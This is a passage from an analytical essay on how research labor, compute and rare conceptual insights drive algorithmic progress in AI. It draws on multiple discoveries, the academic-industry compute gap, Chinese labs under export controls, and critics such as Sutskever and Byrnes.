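Machine learning is at the other extreme. Researchers post papers and code online as soon as they finish them, and they take what they know with them when they move between rival companies. This makes near-simultaneous discoveries more likely but their independence harder to establish. Companies can also find the same method and keep it secret, so outsiders don't learn that it was discovered more than once. A researcher who is halfway to an idea and then sees it in someone else's paper usually drops the project, leaving no record that they would probably have found it too.

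The count also depends on what qualifies as the same idea. Hill and Stein include teams working on closely related proteins. Potter includes a 1926 patent for a transistor that its inventor almost certainly couldn't have built. By a similarly loose standard, highway and residual networks are one multiple, and the Transformer and Facebook's translation model are another. Variational autoencoders may be the only one of the five cases after backpropagation that is clearly a multiple by a strict standard.

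The six cases can't provide a rate for machine learning either, because all of them are famous and most are famous partly for having several finders. A proper count would start from a list of ideas chosen for another reason. Barnett chose his 36 pre-training innovations because Meta and DeepSeek had used them, so they would be a reasonable start. A researcher could then search for an independent version of each and record how many months apart the versions appeared.

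### Ideas that came early or late

Ideas sometimes appear long before they are useful or long after they become possible, and both would be rare if inputs determined when ideas arrive. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early form of the convolutional network in 1980, and Yann LeCun was training such networks to read handwritten digits by 1989. They didn't take over image recognition until AlexNet in 2012, which used graphics chips and more than a million labeled photographs. The inventors had the idea more than two decades before compute and data had grown enough to make it this successful.

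Late ideas are harder to identify because someone has to judge when they first became possible. In an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked Anthropic's Claude to make this judgment for 166 major inventions. Claude estimated when each invention first became plausible and when it first would have been straightforward. Measured against the average of the two dates, 30 inventions came more than a century late, and all but one of those dated from before 1900. The safety pin, for example, seems to have been useful and feasible long before anyone thought of it.

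Since 1900 the delays have been much shorter. Of the 60 inventions from this period, 75% appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward, and all appeared within fifty. These figures are an AI system's guesses, and Potter doesn't guarantee their accuracy. They also leave out any idea that nobody has invented yet, even if it has been feasible since 1950. They still support the input-driven view better than the multiples do, because they compare each invention's date with the date its inputs became available.

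A ten-year delay, though short in the history of technology, is long in AI because algorithmic efficiency compounds quickly. A forecaster who is confident that an idea will arrive within ten years of becoming feasible may still know very little about what AI systems will be able to do in three years.

### Replaceable discoverers and returns to research

The time between an idea's first and second independent discoveries roughly indicates how much later it would have come without its first discoverer. For variational autoencoders it was less than four weeks. For diffusion models it was about four years, if Song and Ermon count as the second discoverers. Delays of weeks or months would hardly affect a long-range forecast, which is a good reason to doubt that progress in machine learning usually depends on particular people.

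Independent rediscovery doesn't support any particular value of r. Suppose every important idea has two finders who publish a month apart. If companies then double their research staff, the next idea might come in half the time, or it might come barely sooner because the new staff mostly repeat what others are doing. Either outcome is consistent with the same history of rediscovery. We also can't infer the effect of a large cut in researchers from a short gap between finders. If half the researchers in a field left, many ideas would lose both their first and second finders.

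Independent rediscoveries also can't show which input mattered. Some chip, dataset or method is always new, so a historian can find a plausible trigger for almost any discovery. To show that compute determines how quickly ideas arrive, a researcher would have to compare groups that had similar knowledge but very different amounts of compute.

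## What does the compute gap between universities and companies show?

Comparing universities with AI companies is a rough test of whether research labor can make up for missing compute. Their researchers have similar training and read the same papers, but the companies have far more chips. If labor can make up the difference, universities should still produce many of the field's better algorithms; otherwise, their contribution should have collapsed as experiments became more expensive. The test is only a rough natural experiment because researchers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Chinese AI companies, which have worked under American chip export controls since 2022, provide a second one.

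### How the gap opened

Few people had expected neural networks to take over AI after AlexNet's success in 2012. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treat this surprise as the start of a natural experiment, because it made compute more valuable for reasons unrelated to any university's plans. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, large technology companies and elite universities increased their participation in the major AI conferences, with the university gains going mainly to the world's top 50. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the widening gap between large companies and non-elite universities to unequal access to compute.

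In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry increasingly dominates compute, large datasets and skilled researchers (summarized in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*). Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% after 2020.

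*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured training compute instead of model size. From about 650 notable models, it selected those in the top quarter for compute when they were released. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The gap in everyday research was smaller. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. Some of these teams had no more computing power than academic teams, but about 30% had more than the best-equipped academic team.

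### Who has the chips now

In 2025 companies produced 87 notable models, universities produced one, and the two collaborated on another five, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%.

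For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the chips they could use for one project. The typical answer was four, for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from cloud providers. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, but *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four in papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Published figures tend to be too low. Hao and colleagues asked first authors about the chips used for 140 papers, and 46% had used more than the paper reported, while 15% had used fewer.

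Renting four chips for a year would cost $53,000 to $105,000, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. In 2024, OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on research and development compute other than final training runs. That would have rented four chips for a year for each of 43,000 to 86,000 researchers.

Academic hardware has improved, but more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) draws hardware details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. The median setup became about 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of four Nvidia A100 chips. It grew 1.7-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If researchers run their chips for as long as they did in 2020, a typical experiment has shrunk about 85-fold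 relative to those models. The sample includes some company papers, so the gap for universities alone could be larger.

Public programs have done little to close the gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run a permanent version (Bruch, 2026). OpenAI planned to spend that much on compute around every six hours in 2026, though the award pays for operating the program and so doesn't measure the compute researchers will get.

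### What universities still contribute

The count of notable models mostly measures training, the step where compute most obviously matters. Research papers measure the other step, and universities still publish most of them. In Hao and colleagues' sample of about 6,500 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, 4,851 had an academic as senior author. The average university published 7.9 of these papers, and the average company published 8.7.

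Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported computing power, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. On average, these papers therefore had roughly 20 to 35 times as much computing power as the others and 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations. If citations measured research output, the elasticity of output with respect to compute would be only about 0.1 to 0.2. This is close to the weight of 0.2 that fits five decades of AI research output and far below the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's budget.

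Citations are a doubtful measure of better algorithms, however. A popular dataset or a criticism of existing models can attract thousands of citations without making any model more efficient. Academic methods that companies adopted are more convincing evidence.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in 2022, makes Transformers faster without changing their results. A Transformer compares every piece of a text with the others, and chips used to write the resulting table to their main memory and read it back. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's faster internal memory. The researchers used it to train GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a common earlier program could. PyTorch, a programming library used throughout the industry, later included FlashAttention. The main inputs to the work were knowledge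 of how chips move data and skill in programming them.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization in 2023. Companies had been training a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then using reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on those predictions. Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that the separate model was unnecessary. Developers could train the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other while keeping the model close to its original behavior. The experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters. Meta then used the method to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion.

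Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton developed a third example, Mamba, as an alternative to the Transformer. Nvidia and IBM have since combined it with Transformer layers in their own models. But Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that training its 2.8-billion-parameter version would take 133 days on four A100s. Someone with typical academic hardware could have had the idea but could not have run an experiment of that size.

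Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how much engineering skill can speed up training on a small number of chips. Training Pythia-1B, an openly available model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100s with default software settings. They tested many combinations of existing techniques, including FlashAttention, and reduced this to 18 days, more than doubling the useful compute. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days with their best settings.

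### The work they left

Academics have largely withdrawn from research that requires training large models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues found that only 17% of the academics they surveyed did any pre-training, and only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Of the papers Hao and colleagues collected, 13% concerned pre-training, 36% post-training and 49% the use of finished models.

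Besiroglu and colleagues found the same pattern across 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. In areas where terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became more common in abstracts, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell, and the relationship was especially strong in language modeling. Leading academic papers on language also rarely covered how to split training across chips or keep large runs stable, which company papers often covered. Many academics instead studied models that companies had released. By 2021, about 3% of NeurIPS papers investigated or experimented with Google's BERT and related models.

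This withdrawal may have slowed companies too. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its training objective, and it took two or three years for controlled experiments to show that they had overestimated the objective's role. Academics are well placed to run such checks, but each one requires training several models that differ in a single detail.

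The compute gap doesn't explain every absence of academics from AI research. Four A100s running at full speed could repeat the experiments behind the original Transformer in about nine hours. An academic today could therefore develop an idea that needs similar experiments, though measuring its full benefit in large models would take far more compute.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

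Chinese AI companies are a better comparison in one respect, because they try to build the same kinds of models as their American rivals. When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it estimated the training cost at $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek needed to find its methods.

Estimates of training compute and ECI scores from Epoch AI show how much some of these companies achieved:

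| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba, China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

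DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about one-ninetieth of the training compute. Kimi K2 Thinking used one-sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 5 points lower. At the slope Cunningham and colleagues use, a 5-point gap corresponds to about a 2.1-fold difference in effective compute. Moonshot's algorithms would therefore have been more than seven times as efficient as OpenAI's. However, Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot had three more months to improve its methods.

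Even so, the Chinese companies stayed behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, their best models trailed the American frontier by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap can look smaller on other measures. According to the AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. Eight points correspond to a 3.4-fold gap in effective compute, so a lag of a few months can still mean a substantial disadvantage.

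The Chinese companies' efficiency has two competing explanations. Brendan Burke, an analyst interviewed in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), credits methods that make the Transformer's comparisons with about a tenth of the compute. He thinks Chinese researchers found these methods because they couldn't just use more chips, which would be an example of directed technical change. In September 2026, however, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of training on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, the American companies' training compute was a hidden input to the Chinese models, and the sevenfold figure greatly overstates the contribution of Moonshot's own discoveries.

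DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Chinese companies' later spending is consistent with a shortage of compute. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion, and that Liang told investors he wanted to spend it within six months. DeepSeek and Z.ai are both building gigawatt-scale data centers. Moonshot had relied on distillation and reinforcement learning, but for Kimi K3 it turned to much larger pre-training and came close to the frontier.

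Brookings lists limited capital alongside export controls among the reasons Chinese startups lack compute. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The export controls are therefore not a clean experiment either, though the controls and the lack of capital both reduce access to compute.

### What else differs between the groups

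Universities have fallen behind companies in computing power and have also lost researchers to them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% did in 2020. If the best researchers go where the compute is, some of the apparent effect of compute is due to talent. Companies also have private data and engineers who specialize in running large clusters, whereas a doctoral student often works alone. These differences make compute look more important than it is.

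Other differences make labor look more important. Much academic research starts with a model that a company has already trained, so it relies on compute that somebody else paid for. Direct preference optimization, for example, would have been of little use without pre-trained models to apply it to. Some academics also borrow hardware. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes internships and joint projects that give them access to company clusters with up to tens of thousands of chips, compared with a few hundred in a typical shared campus cluster. Google provided chips for the 2020 diffusion paper from Berkeley.

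Secrecy biases the published record in the same direction. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that purely industrial teams at NeurIPS were 32 percentage points less likely than purely academic ones to release their code. Stanford HAI reports that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 kept their training code private. A company may have discovered something like FlashAttention earlier and kept it secret. If so, the academic version advanced the frontier less than its fame suggests.

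Nobody has counted how many academic methods the leading companies use, or measured how much each one improved A. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) finds that industry papers disproportionately cite other industry papers, and that compute-intensive research seems to draw relatively little on academic work. This is a reason to expect academia's share to be modest.

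### Which production function fits?

The CES function gives very different predictions, depending on σ, for a laboratory that keeps its staff but has only a hundredth of the compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI and λ at 1, research would be about 5 times slower if σ is 2.6, 22 times slower if σ is 1 and 46 times slower if σ is 0.7. If compute and labor were perfect complements, research would be 100 times slower, and hiring more people wouldn't help.

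The academic record makes the last case implausible for AI research as a whole. University researchers kept finding methods that companies wanted, and some of the best took little more than mathematics or careful programming. But extra labor probably can't easily replace chips in every area either. If it could, academics would have found ways to stay in pre-training, and Chinese companies would have less reason to spend new money on data centers.

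The evidence fits a production function in which σ depends on the kind of research. Labor replaces compute fairly well when researchers can check an idea by proof, by timing code or by adjusting an existing model, but poorly when they have to learn how large models behave during training. This partly supports Davidson's argument that researchers with few chips will move to whatever work needs the least compute. Academics did move, but they gave up much of the research on pre-training. A single σ for the whole field would therefore leave out a change in what gets discovered.

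This may not fully apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. If the company increased its research labor a hundredfold, each researcher would have as little compute as in the example above, but the company could still pool its chips for a few large experiments, which a university with a few hundred chips can't do. The company would also have its own frontier models to study.

Allocations of public compute could help separate the effect of compute from that of talent much better than comparing Stanford with OpenAI. Programs such as NAIRR and the National Science Foundation's ACCESS receive proposals from researchers with similar skills and can't grant every request. An economist could compare groups that narrowly won a large allocation with groups that narrowly missed one, then count how many of their methods companies later adopted.

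## Do rare conceptual ideas escape the model?

University researchers developed FlashAttention and direct preference optimization with few chips, but both methods improve existing kinds of models. Critics of input-based forecasts are concerned with larger ideas that would replace the current way of building AI. They doubt that anyone can predict from the size of research budgets when such an idea will come, and several think companies are spending most of that money on the wrong research.

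### The critics' case

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that research can run short of ideas or of the compute and engineering needed to test them. In the 1990s, he says, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Since 2020 companies have had the computers but have mostly used them in the same way, so there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He attributes this partly to caution, because more compute and data reliably produce a better model, whereas paying researchers to come up with something new may produce nothing.

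Sutskever says current models lack people's ability to generalize. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each maneuver. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, and he doesn't think finding it requires the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he says equal about two of today's.

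Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and that a small company with 50 ideas might not be able to tell which one to test this way. Sutskever answered that his company had raised $3 billion and, unlike its rivals, did not have to spend most of its money on products and customers. In a later clarification reported by The Decoder (2025), he said that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

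A production function can represent much of this. If ideas and compute are complements, a field with plenty of one will be held back by a shortage of the other, and which one is scarce can change over time. Sutskever says that compute was the scarce input in the 1990s. He claims that more compute now adds little, which in the model means that the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is low.

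Two other prominent critics also object more to what companies are building than to the idea that spending matters. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that can use growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But he doubts that large language models are the right method, because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Yann LeCun thinks that predicting text will not give a system an understanding of the physical world, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company working on a different approach.

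The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) believes, as he writes in *Foom & Doom 1*, that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. That algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it allowed people to invent farming and computers without any change to the algorithm itself. He argues that companies make up for the missing core with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

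If Byrnes is right, the usual inputs predict future progress poorly. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects it to reach superintelligence after 0 to 30 more person-years of research, compared with millions in the forecast *AI 2027*. His estimate doesn't cover how much research it would take to get that first impressive result, and he says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success.

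*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) replies to Cotra's compute-based forecast through a series of imagined arguments with forecasters. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 correctly extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. He says forecasters can graph the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about the third.

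Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years by applying it to the past. It seemed to imply that techniques from before the Transformer could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute, which he found implausible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest he was right, since even in models far smaller than GPT-2, their LSTMs needed much more than twice the compute. But those experiments also measured an advance in knowledge, which he had thought nobody could do sensibly.

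He also gave mixtures of experts as an example of a technique that could make AI cheaper. He did not expect it to go anywhere, but said that if it didn't, something else would. DeepSeek and other companies have since built leading models with it. An expert could therefore predict that efficiency would improve without predicting which technique would improve it, and a production function requires only the first prediction.

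Someone can believe that progress depends on unpredictable insights and still expect an early date. According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, when Cotra's median was 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up where her contemporaries challenged them. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky had said was the hardest part to graph.

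The critics make three claims that need different answers: that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, that companies are paying for the wrong kind of research, and that some insights depend on particular people.

### Breakthroughs that arrive by chance

Suppose researchers are looking for one particular breakthrough. At today's level of effort it has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, and the chance is proportional to effort. If effort stays constant, the expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. If effort triples every year, the expected number of arrivals after t years is

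0.05 · (3^t − 1) / ln 3

This reaches one after about 2.9 years, when there is a 63% chance that the breakthrough has come. Nobody can predict which laboratory will find it or what it will look like, but the budget greatly affects when it comes.

| Chance that the breakthrough has arrived | Constant effort | Effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 14 years | 2.5 years |
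| 95% | 60 years | 3.8 years |

Growing effort also narrows the range of likely dates and makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the 5% figure. If the true figure is 0.5%, the expected number of arrivals reaches one after 4.9 years instead of 2.9, but effort would have to be about 220 times today's level by then. If effort stops growing after two years, the wait is 3.4 years at 5% and 23 years at 0.5%. Nobody knows how hard the idea is to find, so forecasts that assume research budgets will level off soon are much less certain.

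The calculation applies to a single idea of constant difficulty, not to a series of breakthroughs. If effort had tripled every year and every breakthrough were equally hard to find, two-thirds of all breakthroughs to date would have come in the most recent year. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) count three major breakthroughs since 2012: AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and large language models, which they date from 2022. These are evenly spaced, and each seems to have taken more effort to find than the last, as expected from the idea-difficulty exponent.

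### Searching for the best idea

The economist Samuel Kortum derived this pattern from a model of chance discovery in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In the simplest version, each piece of research is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and firms use only the best one drawn so far. Progress then depends on how common extremely good techniques are.

Suppose the chance that a draw is better than x is x^(−α), where α is a positive constant. Statisticians call this a heavy tail because the chance falls slowly as x grows. The best of N draws is typically about N^(1/α). If the chance is instead e^(−x), the tail is thin, and the best draw grows only as the natural logarithm of N.

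| Number of draws | Best draw, heavy tail (α = 1) | Best draw, heavy tail (α = 2) | Best draw, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

If a few ideas matter far more than the rest, as critics claim, then the distribution of ideas has a heavy tail, which is the case where a bigger search helps most. With a thin tail, no technique is much better than the next best, so a hundred times as much research barely improves on what people already have. The critics' claim is therefore a reason to expect more from extra research, provided that it draws from the same pool of ideas.

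With a heavy tail, the model implies a law of motion with exponents λ = 1 and φ = 1 − α. A grows 1/α times as fast as the total number of draws, so r is 1/α. The chess estimate of 0.83 for r corresponds to an α of about 1.2, and an r of 2.1 corresponds to an α of 0.48. With a thin tail, r falls toward zero as research continues.

Each new draw is less likely to set a record than the one before, because the chance that the latest of N draws is the best so far is 1/N, whatever the shape of the tail. If the total number of draws triples every year, the field sets records at a constant rate of about 1.1 a year. Kortum used this result to explain why the number of patents had grown so little while research staffs multiplied. When α is 1, half of all records at least double the previous best, and one in ten improves it at least tenfold. At 1.1 records a year, a leap of at least fivefold comes every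 four or five years on average, and one of at least tenfold about every nine. The three breakthroughs since 2012 would fit this process, but they are weak evidence for it because so few events, chosen in hindsight, would fit many other processes too.

But the critics are right that forecasts are unreliable when progress depends on a few large ideas. Take again a 729-fold gain in A over six years, produced either by about 660 improvements of 1% or by two breakthroughs of 27-fold each. If these are the expected numbers and the actual numbers vary by chance, the small improvements will nearly always produce a total gain between about 400-fold and 1,300-fold. With the breakthroughs, there is a 14% chance that none occur and A doesn't improve, and a 14% chance that four or more occur and multiply A by at least 530,000. A forecaster who estimated r from one such period could be badly wrong even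 if research effort caused all the progress.

### Is everyone searching in the same place?

In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas at random from the whole pool. Sutskever complains that real researchers keep drawing from the same part of it. If so, the number of draws overstates how much of the pool they have searched. Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

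They took the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all uses. It was steady for decades, including during the deep learning boom that began in 2012, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Over the same years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%.

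Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors and found that 54% of moves between fields ended in AI. But they sorted papers into only three fields (AI, systems and theory), so the other 46% of moves ended in systems or theory and could all have been departures from AI. Still, AI gained more researchers than it lost every year.

Their central claim is that each breakthrough brings a burst of new ideas and then a steeper decline. They counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. The share of new nouns jumped after both AlexNet and the Transformer, then fell back each time. The total number of active ideas also fell below the ceiling that Lu and colleagues had fitted to it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer.

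New nouns are a poor proxy for new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were both ordinary words long before 2017, so this method could miss the most important idea of the period. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can describe new methods in familiar words, and that a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. The share of new nouns also tends to fall mechanically, because each noun can be new only once.

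The fitted ceilings are even weaker evidence. The curve for each period has six adjustable parameters, and the period between AlexNet and the Transformer contains at most six yearly observations, so the curve could fit almost any series that short. Lu and colleagues say that the years since 2022 are too few for a definite conclusion. They also checked their results with other ways of extracting nouns and phrases, which shows that the pattern in the vocabulary is real but not that it measures ideas.

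The more serious gap is that they measured attention rather than progress. Algorithmic efficiency grew several-fold a year while the keywords became more concentrated. Perhaps it grew that fast because researchers were working on the same kind of model and could use one another's results. The harm from concentration would appear only later, when the field needed something it had stopped working on. Lu and colleagues argue that this is the danger, because breakthroughs combine older ideas and a field that converges completely leaves fewer to combine.

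There is some direct evidence that distant ideas matter. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) asked 184 computer science researchers which earlier papers had shaped their recent work. Of the papers they credited, 49.5% came from outside their project's subject area. This supports the case for variety, but it also means researchers in a concentrated field still read outside it.

### Can companies change direction?

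Economists would expect falling returns to correct some of this. Suppose a field has made a million draws from a thin-tailed pool and 10,000 from a heavy-tailed one with an α of 2. If 10,000 of the million draws had gone to the second pool instead, the best result would be 0.07% worse in the first pool and 41% better in the second. A company that noticed the difference would move researchers to the second pool, and it would need to move only a few.

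Companies have changed direction before, turning to reinforcement learning when gains from pre-training became more expensive. Sutskever says that, judging by what people post online, they now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Investors have also put $3 billion into his search for an alternative, so some funding goes to people who think the main approach is incomplete.

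Effort on new approaches may grow even if its share of total effort shrinks. If total effort triples every year while the share devoted to new approaches halves, effort on new approaches still grows by half each year. In the earlier example, the expected number of breakthroughs then reaches one after 5.5 years. The wait is 20 years only if the share falls by two-thirds every year, which would cancel the growth in total effort.

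But a company has reasons to wait too long. It has to pay for the search even if it fails, and its rivals also benefit if it succeeds. Sutskever expects that when one company demonstrates a new kind of learner, its rivals won't know how it works but will know that it can exist, as happened when OpenAI announced o1. Each company would therefore prefer another to take the risk. A company that moved its chips away from scaling would also have a worse product to sell in the meantime. Companies are therefore likely to change direction after returns have visibly fallen, and a forecast should allow for a slow period before the new direction works.

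The returns to skill may also differ between the two kinds of research. A comment on a LessWrong page by Byrnes describes much current work as blind trial and error, in which being cleverer soon stops helping because researchers still have to run each experiment. On this view, the millions of person-years in *AI 2027* might be realistic for refining language models but far too high for research based on understanding. If so, a single r estimated from the first kind of work would be weak evidence about the second.

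### Do some insights depend on particular people?

When Patel asked what a million copies of Sutskever would achieve, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns, because research needs "people who think differently rather than the same". He said his own research is guided by a sense of how AI should work, drawn from the brain and a preference for simple, beautiful ideas. He relies on this sense most when experiments contradict it. A failed experiment can mean the idea is wrong or the code has a bug, and a researcher without a strong prior belief will often give up on a good idea too early.

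This is a reason to doubt that L can be a simple headcount, but the supply of rare talent can still depend on the size of the field. Suppose that one researcher in a million could have a certain insight. The 3.7 million authors whom Lu and colleagues followed would include about four such people on average, with a 2% chance of including none. In a field a tenth that size, the chance of having none would be 69%. Larger budgets that attract more people therefore make it more likely that the field includes someone who could have the insight.

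The claim is harder to answer if money attracts the wrong people, or if employers assign the right people to what everyone else is doing. The people in Sutskever's story about the 1990s worked with little funding, for reasons of their own, and the spending came later. Independent rediscovery suggests that such people usually have substitutes, at least once the preceding step is public. It is much less reassuring about an unfashionable idea that only a handful of people take seriously, because losing one of them could delay it for a long time.

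### Was past progress smooth?

A sudden jump in capability would be hard to predict from inputs that grow steadily, so it matters how often technologies have jumped. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps in dozens of historical series. They found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These included the first nuclear weapon, measured by explosive energy per kilogram, and the transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message from days to minutes.

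The ten cases show that large jumps are possible, but their small number suggests that such jumps are unusual. Some resulted more from spending than from insight. The steamship Great Eastern, for example, was just built much larger than any earlier ship. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier are rare in technologies with a large potential profit. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, but neither had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it.

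A single large idea can produce a smooth curve of AI progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute, so the effect of one paper can look on a graph like six years of steady algorithmic progress. The steady rise in the ECI therefore doesn't prove that progress consists of many small steps. It does suggest that a conceptual breakthrough need not cause an abrupt jump, because companies may have to scale up before they benefit much from it.

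Byrnes expects the next breakthrough to be different because it would need so little compute that its effects would not be spread over several years. The history of the Transformer, or of any other advance that became more useful as companies bought more chips, can't rule this out.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes used a mathematical example to argue that spending money may not produce an insight. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had resisted every attempt at a proof despite a $1 million prize. In 2025, Byrnes considered whether companies would have solved it by spending billions of dollars on it for a decade, and wrote, "Maybe! But not necessarily." A proof found with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026, and AI has also solved other famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

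This is substantial evidence against a strict version of the critics' view. The hypothesis was a standard example of a problem that needs a great mind, and generations of excellent mathematicians had worked on it. It was resolved within a few years of companies spending heavily on reasoning models. If compute can help produce conceptual results in mathematics, it is harder to argue that it can't do so in AI research.

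In mathematics, though, a computer can check a formal proof cheaply and with certainty, so a system can succeed even if almost all its attempts are wrong. AI research often lacks such a check. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a million checks cost $10,000 at one cent each, but $10 billion if each check is a $10,000 training run. A training run is also a less reliable test, because a good idea can look bad in a small model or fail because of poor settings.

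The gap is narrower for some AI ideas. Researchers can check the derivation behind direct preference optimization mathematically, and they can verify that FlashAttention gives the right result and then time it. More compute should produce more ideas of this sort. A new theory of how a system could learn as efficiently as a person would be harder to check, since its main benefit might appear only after long training.

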